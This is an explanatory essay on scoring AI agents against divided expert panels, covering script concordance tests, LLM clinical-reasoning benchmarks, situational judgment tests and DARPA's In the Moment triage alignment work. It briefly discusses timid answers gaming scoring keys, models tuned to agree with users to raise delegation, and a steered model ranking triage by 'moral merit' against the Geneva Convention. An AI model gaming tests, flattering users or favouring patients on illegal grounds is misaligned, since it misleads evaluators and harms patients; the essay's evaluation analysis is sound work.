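Each item in a script concordance test presents a short case, a hypothesis and a new fact, and the examinee judges whether the fact makes the hypothesis more or less likely. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The physician is considering a stroke and then learns that the patient uses a vaginal estrogen cream once a day. The physician rates the effect of this fact from −2, if it almost rules out a stroke, to +2, if it almost proves one. Smaller shifts get −1 or +1, and 0 means that the cream makes no difference.

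The word "script" comes from a theory that physicians store their knowledge of a disease as a linked set, which comes to mind early in a consultation and guides how they interpret later findings. This closely resembles the pattern recognition in Klein's account of fire officers. "Concordance" means agreement with a panel.

The supplier's e-mail fits the format. If a treasurer suspects fraud and then learns that the supplier complained about its bank last spring, fraud becomes a little less likely. If she instead finds the supplier's usual signature at the bottom of the e-mail, a good answer is probably 0, because a thief can copy a signature.

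Custers (2018) notes in *The script concordance test* that the examinee receives both the hypothesis and the new fact. The test therefore covers only one step of judgment, and an agent that would never suspect fraud on its own could still do well on it.

To make the key, panel members take the test alone. Every answer then earns this credit:

credit = panelists who chose the answer / panelists who chose the most popular answer

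*Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing these tests, gives an example in which 15 panelists chose −2, two chose −1 and one chose 0. An examinee earns 15/15 = 1 for −2, 2/15 = 0.13 for −1, 1/15 = 0.07 for 0, and nothing for the other two answers. The test score is the average credit times 100.

Lubarsky and colleagues say a high-stakes test needs at least 15 panelists, and warn that scores become much less reliable with fewer than ten. *Pain Management in Older Adults* used the test to assess a training course, with a panel of 13 geriatricians. It describes the scores as reflecting agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

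### One divided panel and four scoring rules

The credit rule works equally well for a choice among actions. Suppose ten treasurers consider the supplier payment. Six hold the payment and escalate, three pay the old account, and one pays the new account. (*On line clinical reasoning assessment with Script Concordance test in urology*, a French pilot study, explains its scoring with the same split.) Three agents then face the case many times. The first always holds the payment and escalates, the second always pays the old account, and the third varies from run to run, choosing the three actions in the panel's proportions of 6:3:1.

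| Scoring rule | Always holds | Always pays old account | Mixes 6:3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority key | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Defensible set (hold, or pay old account) | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Distribution matching | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

Under partial credit, the three actions earn 1, 3/6 and 1/6, so the mixing agent averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. The distribution-matching score is one minus the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's shares and the panel's. For the agent that always holds, the differences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Half their sum is 0.4, so its score is 0.6.

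A **majority key** rewards an agent for predicting the most popular answer. If two of the six experts who held the payment had preferred to pay the old account, the two consistent agents would swap scores, even though neither had changed its behavior. The key also gives paying the old account the same low score as paying a possible thief.

**Partial credit.** Partial credit ranks the agents in the same order as the majority key, but with smaller gaps. An agent still scores highest by always choosing the most popular answer, although a minority view loses fewer marks. Partial credit also gives a sixth of a mark for sending $200,000 to an unverified account, because one treasurer would have done so.

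Partial credit can also make an agent look better than the experts. The treasurers' average score on this item is 0.77, calculated the same way as the mixing agent's. If the evaluator scores each treasurer against the other nine, which is fairer, the average falls to 0.70. An agent that has learned only which answer is most popular scores 1, so beating the average expert on such a test is weak evidence of better judgment.

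**Defensible set.** An agent loses marks only for doing something that competent treasurers couldn't justify, as the courts' reasoning about negligence suggests. The two consistent agents tie, and the mixing agent loses a tenth of a mark because it pays the new account one time in ten. This seems the best of the four rules for an agent that will act on its own. But it can't rank agents that stay inside the set, and an evaluator who admits too many answers to the set will give everyone full marks.

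**Distribution matching.** The mixing agent scores highest because it reproduces the panel's disagreement, which is useful for simulating a profession. But a company that sent this agent the same e-mail ten times would get about six holds, three payments to the old account and one to the new, and that variation is noise. Matching a panel's shares also differs from calibration, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes.

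An evaluator can get most of the benefit of distribution matching by asking the agent how many of ten treasurers would hold the payment. The agent can then report disagreement among treasurers without choosing its own action at random.

In a small panel, one expert's choice can change partial credit substantially. If one treasurer switches from holding to paying the old account, the split becomes 5:4:1 and the partial credit for paying the old account rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In a panel of 20 with the same original proportions, one such switch raises it only to 0.64. Small panels also make distribution matching less accurate. If a whole profession is evenly split between two actions, the share choosing either action in a random panel of ten will differ from 50 percent by about 12 points on average, so an agent that matched the profession perfectly would average only 0.88.

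Medical education researchers have also compared scoring rules. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods applied to the script concordance* (2005) compared two partial-credit rules and three single-best-answer rules on a test about kidney disease. Lubarsky and colleagues report that the five performed much alike statistically. This doesn't settle which rule suits an agent, because equally reliable rules can reward different things. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, likewise treat the scoring methods as different interpretations of what the test measures.

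### The advantage of timid answers

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) made the most serious criticism of the test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*. They advised against partial-credit scoring altogether, for three reasons.

They found logical inconsistencies in the keys that partial credit produces. Suppose five of ten panelists think a fact makes fraud more likely and five think it makes fraud less likely. Both answers earn full marks, but an examinee who answers 0, halfway between them, gets nothing.

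They also objected to how researchers had measured reliability. Most had relied on coefficient alpha, which reflects how strongly examinees' results on different items correlate. A high alpha doesn't show that a second panel would have produced the same key, or that the same panel would have done so a month later. An evaluator with a large panel can check part of this by splitting it at random, making a key from each half, and seeing whether both keys rank the agents in the same order.

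Their third objection matters most for language models. Answers at the ends of the scale score lower on average than answers near the middle, whatever the examinee knows. Suppose a panel of 15 answers two items. On the first, eight panelists choose +2, six choose +1 and one chooses 0, so an examinee who answers +1 scores 6/8 = 0.75. On the second, eight choose +1, two choose +2 and five choose 0, so an examinee who answers +2 scores 2/8 = 0.25. Both examinees are one step from the most popular answer, but the one who gave the more extreme answer loses three times as much credit.

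When Lineberry and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier test, they found that examinees could have raised their scores greatly by never using −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every item, without reading any of them, would have outscored most examinees.

Lubarsky and colleagues replied that the reanalyzed test had a panel of only eight. They repeated the exercise on three tests whose panels had at least 15 members:

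| Test | Average of real examinees | Always answering 0 | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

Always answering 0 no longer beats most people, so the larger panels seem to help. It still scores well above guessing, and in radiation oncology it slightly beats the average medical student, who scored 51.6. In their reply to critics, Lubarsky and colleagues call this a significant threat to the test's validity, but they found no sign that real examinees had used the strategy. That is less reassuring for AI, because a developer who trained a model on such items could unintentionally reinforce overly cautious answers.

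There are several repairs, each with a drawback. In the radiation oncology test, Lubarsky and colleagues removed items on which 0 was the panel's most popular answer. Once such items made up less than 7 percent of the test, a person who always answered 0 scored more than two standard deviations below the average. They also cite work in which test-takers no longer gained by avoiding the ends of the scale once the panel's most popular answer was at an end on half the items. Lineberry and colleagues preferred a three-point scale, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries. But Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that, in their data, random guessing would score 8 to 15 points higher on a three-point scale than on a five-point one.

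Removing the items whose best answer is 0 would do more harm than good in a test for agents. Those items test whether someone can recognize that a fact doesn't matter, which an agent with 600 messages in its mailbox has to do constantly.

Some evidence also supports the test. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. This fits the idea that scores rise with experience, although the 5.5-point gap is small compared with the spread among students. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students explain their answers in writing. Nearly all the answers that earned credit came with reasoning that matched the experts', so the students weren't just lucky. But the panel was also the standard for judging the reasoning, so an error shared by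 the whole panel would have counted as sound.

### Models that treat every fact as a clue

The largest comparison of language models with people on this test is *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), by Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues. They assembled 750 items from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

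PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives scores for five of the ten models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| o1-preview | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

On several of the ten datasets, models matched or beat the students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, beat three models that do. The team's earlier preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already reported that o1-preview trailed GPT-4o by five points, and called this surprising because o1-preview usually did better on medical benchmarks.

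The models' use of the scale helps explain the result. Reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often and "underused the 0 response", according to the paper as quoted in Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. About 30 percent of the items contained a red herring that should have left the hypothesis unchanged. Models treated these red herrings as significant about 90 percent of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. McCoy blames fine-tuning that encourages confident, helpful answers.

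That account is plausible, but the scoring rule also penalizes these habits for reasons unrelated to medicine. On the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, always answering 0, which can be done without reading the questions, earned about 52 or 53. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview earned 52.1 here. The tests are different, so the comparison is loose, but Gemini clearly knows more about medicine than a score near that level suggests. Part of its deficit may come from choosing +2 where a physician with the same belief would choose +1. An evaluator can easily check this by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 and rescoring the answers. If a model's score rises sharply, much of its deficit came from how it used the scale.

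Wrong answers on the red herrings are harder to explain away, since a model that answers +1 to an irrelevant fact has also moved in a direction. Even so, a very literal reader could defend that answer. If a fact is 1.2 times as common among frauds as among genuine e-mails, it raises a 10 percent chance of fraud to just under 12 percent. Fraud has become "more likely", though most treasurers would answer 0. Asking the model for a probability before and after it sees the fact would show whether it makes tiny, reasonable adjustments or large ones in response to every clue.

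### ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to real emergency-room records and newer models. The benchmark contains 25,174 clinical notes from 3,437 patients at a large academic hospital. For 194 cases, an emergency physician wrote a short scenario with three to five possible diagnoses, then revealed evidence in steps, such as a laboratory result or a scan. At each step, the model rates the effect of the new evidence from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. Unlike the independent items in a traditional test, these steps require the model to keep revising its view of the same patient.

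Two attending physicians independently rated each of these 787 items, and a third settled their disagreements to give each item a single consensus answer. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6 percent of the time, so nearly half of the answer key depends on how the third resolved a disagreement.

This gives up the main idea of the script concordance test, which was to preserve the experts' disagreement. Mehandru and colleagues explain that a traditional panel would have taken too much time from too many specialists. That is a fair reason, and two raters couldn't have provided much of a distribution anyway. But a model that sided with the overruled physician loses marks, and the score doesn't show how often that physician had good reasons.

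Some of the softness returns in the scoring, which uses weighted kappa. This is a version of kappa for ordered scales, and McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend it where some disagreements are worse than others:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its distance from the consensus on the scale. If the consensus is +2, an answer of +1 counts as a quarter of a full disagreement and −2 counts as a whole one. An answer closer to the consensus gets more partial credit here, whether or not any physician gave it.

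| Model | Belief updates (weighted kappa) | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 64.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 49.5% |

The 0.69 is hard to judge because the physicians' 52.6 percent is simple agreement, not a kappa. The rankings of the final diagnoses allow a closer comparison. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.77 with each other, and the best model's correlated at 0.63 with the consensus. A consensus should be easier to match than one individual, so the models seem to fall short.

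Extended reasoning again brought no clear benefit. GPT-5.2 Thinking was no better than GPT-5.2 at updating, and Claude 4.5 Thinking was slightly worse than its base model at keeping the diagnoses in the right order. But not all reasoning models showed the overreaction that McCoy's team found. Mehandru and colleagues counted 737 nonzero updates from Claude 4.5 Thinking and only 323 from GPT-5.2 Thinking.

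Mehandru and colleagues think the models struggle more with revising beliefs than with medical knowledge, but their evidence is mixed. Their main support is that GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70 to 86 percent when it also read the physician's rationale for each step. The rationales add no new clinical facts, but they give away part of the answer, since one of them calls a diagnosis the least likely on the list. Accuracy also declined over the later steps of a case, which fits their view. However, seven of the eight models named the correct diagnosis less often when they received all the evidence at once than when they worked through it in steps, which counts against it.

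The benchmark also compares models' output with hospital records for a much larger group of patients. GPT-5.2's combined output on diagnosis and admission was consistent with the records in 87 percent of the more serious cases but only 37 percent of the milder ones. Mehandru and colleagues see a general tendency to treat patients as sicker than they were. The equivalent in the payments office is an agent that catches most fraud but also delays payment to most honest suppliers.

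Models have improved greatly since these tests, and no script concordance scores for models released in 2026 seem to be public. The closest recent work uses fixed answer keys. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that were getting better at the final diagnosis when they had full information, but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when they had little. Mehandru and colleagues report that reasoning models had a clear advantage in that study, which suggests that a test's format and answer key can affect which kind of model looks better.

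### Situational judgment tests and their keys

In a situational judgment test, test-takers decide what to do rather than what to believe, which is what they judge in a script concordance test. The answer key for a situational judgment test can come from experts, an examining body or ordinary people, and what a score means depends on the source.

Mittelstädt and colleagues used a teamwork test with an unusually well-supported answer key, based on 109 experts' ratings of how effective four actions would be in each of 12 situations. The key was not public. Test-takers choose the best and worst action in each situation. Each choice gains a point if it matches the key and loses one if it is the opposite, so scores run from −24 to +24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Gemini averaged 13.9, and 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2.

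Those averages don't show that all five chatbots missed the experts' best action in one situation. None of them picked it in any of ten runs, while 59 percent of the applicants did. If an evaluator had used a panel of these chatbots to make the key, the chatbots would have agreed in rejecting the experts' answer. Gemini and another chatbot also sometimes rated the same action best in one run and worst in another. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution that the experts were Western, so a high score may partly show that a model shares Western norms.

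In April 2026, Ahmed and colleagues gave a British doctors' exam paper with an official key to six newer chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Overall scores ranged from 59 to 71 percent, with no statistically significant differences between models. The chatbots would probably score higher as real candidates, because the exam gives partial credit for near misses that the researchers marked as wrong. Scores varied far more on individual items than overall. On one ranking question, Claude earned all five marks and Grok earned none.

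AI researchers often use scoring keys that are cheaper than an expert panel's. In *Measure what Matters*, a model judge rated the quality of all the machine-written tests. Its agreement with the psychologist and the patrol officer averaged a respectable kappa of 0.63, but ranged from perfect on some criteria to no better than chance on others. An evaluator should check the judge's agreement with experts on each criterion before using it to rate the rest of the material.

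*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) uses the distribution of ten annotators' choices in each scenario as its answer key. Models answer in their own words but must recommend only one of the two courses of action. Models differed most from people in the scenarios where people were most divided.

Some of that gap is arithmetic, because a model that gives the same answer every time is 10 points away from a 90:10 split and 50 points away from a 50:50 split, even if it always sides with the majority where there is one. Such consistency is often desirable in an agent. It would be more revealing to measure how often the model sides with the minority when eight or nine of the ten annotators agreed.

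## Scoring an agent against one decision-maker

A company that trusts its treasurer may want an agent that, while she is on a plane, handles the supplier's payment as she would. An evaluator can then score the agent against her decisions, without combining the answers of a divided panel of ten treasurers.

The largest test of this idea is In the Moment, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained the reasoning in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Evaluating AI usually requires people to agree on the right outcome, but in combat or disaster relief, trusted people often disagree. Turek borrowed a solution from medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about where an organ's edge lies. Evaluators there accept an algorithm's boundary if it falls within the range of boundaries that experts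 draw.

In the Moment matches the algorithm to a particular person within the spread of decision-makers. DARPA now says the aim is to find out whether this makes people more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to AI. The researchers started with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides which casualties to treat first.

### Measuring how a medic decides

The researchers describe a person's way of deciding by a set of attributes, meaning tendencies that lead one competent medic to choose differently from another. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew six from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts. They include risk aversion, sticking to protocol, and continuing to care for a current patient instead of switching to a new one. The program's main trial with military staff, which McVay, de Visser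 and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe, used four:

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score does |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Favors patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when triage becomes dangerous |
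| Search or stay | Leaves current patients to look for more casualties |

Researchers measure an attribute by giving the medic probes, short scenarios that each end in a choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) includes one with two casualties and five possible actions. A medic who wants the most survivors treats the patient with better odds, while another medic goes to the one who is more badly hurt.

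Cohn's team stores the answers as a distribution, which records how often the medic's choices fall at each level of the attribute. When the team tried a single number per attribute, alignment scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems built to match the target perfectly.

Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. Sampling error helps explain why. If a medic would choose the larger number of survivors 80 percent of the time, an estimate from 12 probes will typically be off by about 12 percentage points, and one from 40 probes by about 6. Because 30 to 50 probes is a lot for one medic to answer, the team used fewer and smoothed the results with kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small bump and adds up the bumps. The resulting curve is easier to compare with other curves, but it contains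 no more information about the medic than the dozen answers used to produce it.

### Steering a model to the profile

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the attribute in its instructions. Hu and colleagues tried this on 62 triage scenarios in which each option is labeled high or low on an attribute. A model that ignores its instructions scores about 50 percent, because each choice matches one of the two targets. The best model, a version of Llama 2, reached 83 percent on high targets and 86 percent on low ones after the team sampled it repeatedly under both instructions and weighed the answers against each other. The scenario writers deliberately made the labels obvious, so these results mostly show that the model could follow an instruction about values.

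*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1, guided by a few worked examples. A formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.8 for search-or-stay and 0.3 for personal safety. If the model scores "search the next building" at 0.9 and 0.1, its distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. If it scores "stay behind cover with this patient" at 0.1 and 0.6, the distance is 0.76, so the system chooses to search. An evaluator can inspect the scores to see whether a strange choice came from a mis-scored option or from the target itself.

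### Scoring the match

Cohn and colleagues compare a person's profile with a system's by Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the system's and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all the options, of P × log₂(P / M). Identical distributions give 0, and distributions with no overlap give 1.

Take the medic who favors more survivors 80 percent of the time and the worst-injured patient 20 percent of the time, and a system that splits 40:60. The average is 60:40. The medic's term is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4), or 0.132. The system's term is 0.117, and half the sum is about 0.12. Other systems compare with the same medic like this:

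| System's split (more survivors : worst injured) | Divergence from the medic |
|---|---|
| 80:20 | 0 |
| 100:0 | 0.11 |
| 40:60 | 0.12 |
| 20:80 | 0.28 |

The system that always goes for more survivors scores barely higher than the 40:60 system. This seems wrong, because only the first system shares the medic's main priority. It loses marks because it never departs from that priority, whereas the medic does so one time in five. If the medic had good reasons in those cases, the system should lose marks. If the medic was tired, the score penalizes the system for leaving out noise, much as matching a panel's distribution does. Repeating a few probes in disguised form would help distinguish good reasons from fatigue.

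Matching profiles can also hide disagreement about individual patients. Suppose a medic favors more survivors in five of ten probes, and a system does so in the other five. Their divergence is 0, but they never make the same decision. An evaluator should therefore also report how often they agree case by case.

### What the military medics preferred

The first trials gave mixed results. In a dry run with 32 medics, nurses, physicians and paramedics, Cohn's team found that alignment did not significantly predict trust. The team attributed this partly to having only about 12 probes per attribute. The next study used six probes per scenario but added scores showing how badly each patient was hurt. This time, alignment on saving the most lives predicted trust and delegation, but alignment on patients' later quality of life did not do so reliably. The team then rescored that study by comparing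 each person's answers with those of a larger reference group, and alignment predicted trust on both attributes. Because the team developed the new scoring after the old scoring gave weaker results, this finding needs to be confirmed with new participants.

McVay and colleagues recruited a larger sample of 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered probes on the four attributes. The researchers then showed each participant decisions by an unsteered baseline system and by systems set to the available targets most and least similar to that participant, and the participants rated how much they trusted each system.

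Participants trusted a system more when its decisions matched their own more closely. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems followed one attribute and 0.23 when they followed several. When they had to choose between an aligned system and the baseline, participants chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time.

A correlation of 0.23 is small. It means that alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust (0.23 squared). The trial also deliberately included systems badly misaligned with the participant, and such extremes usually make a correlation larger than it would be among systems a medic might be offered in practice.

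The 85 percent figure is compatible with this. Some people are more trusting than others, which makes a difference between two systems harder to detect in ratings but cancels out when one person compares the systems directly. However, a forced choice can't show whether the participant would have delegated to either system.

The program also tested whether the profile predicts behavior outside a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues put people in a virtual-reality scene with casualties, where they could move and act freely. Their earlier answers predicted, among other things, the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. This is encouraging because a person can state a priority when choosing from a list and forget it in a crisis. But the slides reporting the result give no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how well the profile predicts any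 one medic's behavior.

A journal paper followed in October 2025, and its title states the program's central claim: *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*. The same month, British military medics took part in a trial that used the program's methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defense research laboratory, Dstl, describes the trial. The medics learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they were judging was an AI.

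### Delegation is weak evidence of soundness

All these trials measure whether people want to hand decisions to a system, which they may do for bad reasons. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians who had no medical or triage training. They too trusted the AI more when it made the choices they had made, and their odds of giving it a higher rating were 1.87 times as large. Their preference arose without the expertise to tell a sound triage decision from a poor one. Military medics have that expertise, but their preference for a system that agrees with them could also arise without drawing on it. A medic who habitually overlooks internal bleeding would probably like a system that overlooks it too.

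*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) includes delegation, rules, routines and small steps among the strategies for deciding how to decide. People often adopt these strategies to save effort. A tired medic might therefore delegate to a system she considers mediocre, so her choice to delegate doesn't show whether the system is good enough to delegate to.

This matters more once delegation becomes a target. Kitware, which built some of the steered systems, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that DARPA wants the share of decisions people delegate to rise from 60 percent in the first phase to 85 percent in the second, which concerns cybersecurity. Developers could reach the 85 percent figure by making systems better or by making them agree with their users more, and the delegation rate alone wouldn't show which they had done.

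### Separating values from accuracy

A better test would measure separately whether an agent shares the decision-maker's goals and whether it is right about the facts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats these as distinct considerations in working out when delegating is rational. It adds a third, reach, which covers the options and problems an agent has access to that the person doesn't.

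In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. On average opening pays 2, so she always opens. Bob can look into a different box first, which rules out one of the three values. But Bob's values differ from hers. Half the time he treats every payoff as 4 higher than it is for Alice, and half the time as 3 lower. It helps to add an imaginary Bob who has the same information but shares Alice's values:

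| Who decides | How often the decision matches Alice's | Average payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100% | 2.00 |
| Bob, with Alice's values | 67% | 2.33 |
| Bob, with his own values | 67% | 1.92 |

Both Bobs disagree with Alice equally often, but one would improve on her decisions and the other would make them slightly worse. An evaluator who scored only agreement could not tell them apart. That evaluator would also rate a perfect copy of Alice above both, even though the better-informed Bob would be better for her than the copy.

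Herrmann and colleagues also prove that someone who is willing to delegate *every* decision to an agent must regard its values as almost identical to her own. She can rationally delegate one kind of decision to an agent with somewhat different values if it is accurate enough. A good alignment score in triage can therefore support delegating only triage, and only if there is separate evidence that the system assesses injuries correctly.

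Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how to separate the two. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query asked what the patient should do. They used both sets of answers to infer a cost ratio, which is the number of unnecessary referrals a model treats as equal to one missed emergency. If the ratio is *c*, the model should send the patient to hospital whenever the probability is above 1 / (1 + *c*), which is about 17 percent for a ratio of 5.

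Yamin and colleagues started from an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught only 48 percent of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was very good at ranking cases by how likely they were to be emergencies. When the researchers told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50 percent more emergencies without more false alarms. Most of the failure therefore seems to lie in how the service weighed the two errors rather than in poor medical knowledge. This explanation is incomplete, since the service did worse than its inferred priorities alone would predict, and the researchers couldn't reproduce its exact setup.

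The same method works for the supplier payment, where the threshold of a 20 percent chance of fraud corresponds to a cost ratio of 4. Over many such e-mails, an evaluator can compare the agent's probabilities with which e-mails turned out to be fraudulent, and its cost ratio with the treasurer's.

### The case for an adjustable agent

DARPA's argument for steering systems toward individual decision-makers is stronger than its evidence from trust ratings. Turek objected to building one set of risk values into a military system because a commander's intent changes between situations. A medic with two patients and a helicopter on the way should take different risks from a medic with forty patients and no helicopter.

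Yamin and colleagues found that models given no priorities still behaved as if they had some. These implied priorities varied from model to model and with how long the same model reasoned, and clinicians could not easily have predicted them. Stating the priorities lets someone check them but may not fully control them, because models differed in how well they followed the stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed.

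Adams and colleagues add that standard training on human feedback reflects only people's average preferences. If half of all medics would search for more casualties and half would stay with their patients, the average may not match any medic's policy, and a commander might reasonably prefer either choice.

### Two attributes that conflict with the law

Affiliation focus and merit focus are different. Under Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949), "only urgent medical reasons" may determine the order of treatment. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War* (2019), a chapter of its medical doctrine, lists treatment decisions on any other basis as an example of a violation. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Wounded And Sick* states that a medic may therefore have to treat an enemy before a Canadian.

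Steering can make a model break this rule. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief is more badly hurt, and the unsteered model treats him first. When steered to reward moral conduct, the model treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". The Convention doesn't cover street accidents, but on a battlefield the same setting would make a wounded attacker wait behind a less seriously wounded victim.

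Military medical practice is less impartial than the Convention suggests. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* argues that medical impartiality is not absolute, because mass-casualty rules can require medics to get their own soldiers back into battle before treating people with worse wounds. In the *Clinical Partnering* case, eligibility rules normally send local casualties to a local hospital, even a much poorer one. These rules are controversial, but an authority sets them for every medic and can be made to defend them, and they don't entitle an individual medic to favor friends.

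Researchers can measure a bias without endorsing it, and they need to know which biases medics have. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a choice between patients with comparable injuries, where urgency doesn't determine who is treated first. But the Convention doesn't support using the patient's unit as the tiebreaker, and the medic could instead treat whoever is nearer. The trust trials also have no way to penalize a system for such a choice. If a medic favors his own unit and delegates to a system that does the same, the result counts as a success.

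### Which differences to copy

Search-or-stay has two defensible ends, so an agent should match its decision-maker there. Merit focus and affiliation focus each have one acceptable end, and an evaluator should hold the agent to that end whatever the decision-maker's profile looks like. Other differences between professionals can be sorted in much the same way:

| Difference | How to score the agent |
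|---|---|
| When to leave a patient and search for others | Match the decision-maker |
| How much danger a medic should accept | Match the medic who runs the risk, within the law and orders |
| How bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm | Match whoever has the authority to set that priority |
| Favoring one's own unit, or punishing the blameworthy | Count it as a fault |
| How likely a patient is to die without treatment | Compare with outcomes, not with the decision-maker |
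| Different answers to the same case on different days | Don't copy it |

Personal safety should be treated as adjustable partly because the law allows some discretion over it. The Canadian handbook says that members need not endanger their lives to recover the wounded.

The person whose decisions the agent copies doesn't always have the authority to set its priorities. The treasurer's company might want an agent to learn her caution about changed bank details from her past decisions. But if those decisions also show that she pays a former colleague's firm before suppliers with older invoices, the agent that matches her best will do the same. The company should decide how cautious it wants the agent to be, and remove the preference for the former colleague's firm from the profile.

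## Grading long written answers with checklists, rankings and model judges

The tests so far have mostly ended in a choice or a number, which an evaluator can compare with an answer key, but much professional work ends in a document. Suppose the treasurer asks the agent for a memo on how the company should handle changed bank details from now on. Ten competent treasurers would all write different memos, and several would be good. An evaluator can score the agent's memo using a checklist, a ranking or a model judge.

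A checklist, or rubric, breaks a good answer into statements that a grader marks true or false, such as "names who may release a payment when the manager is away". Using one assumes that its author can say in advance what a good memo contains, and that the memo's quality is roughly the sum of its parts.

In a blind ranking, graders order several unlabeled memos from best to worst. Nobody has to list criteria beforehand, because the method assumes only that experts can recognize better work. But the best of six bad memos still comes first, and a loss counts the same whether the memo had a worse layout or would have sent money to a thief.

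For an overall rating, graders score each memo from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning or clarity. They can give credit for a good idea that a checklist's author didn't think of. The method assumes that all graders mean the same thing by a 3, but they may not.

### EuroExec

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with checklists, rankings and model judges. They recruited 47 people with business experience in Europe, who wrote 413 questions about executive decisions, each based on a case the writer had worked on. For each question, the writer also made a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements for the answer. Six models then answered every question without files or tools.

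One question concerns a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue. Its board wants a higher profit margin and 20 percent more revenue within five years, without exceeding a debt limit. The model must write a one-page memo recommending one of three options: opening 300 stores in northern Italy, forming a joint venture with an Italian chain, or investing mainly in automation at home while running a small Italian trial.

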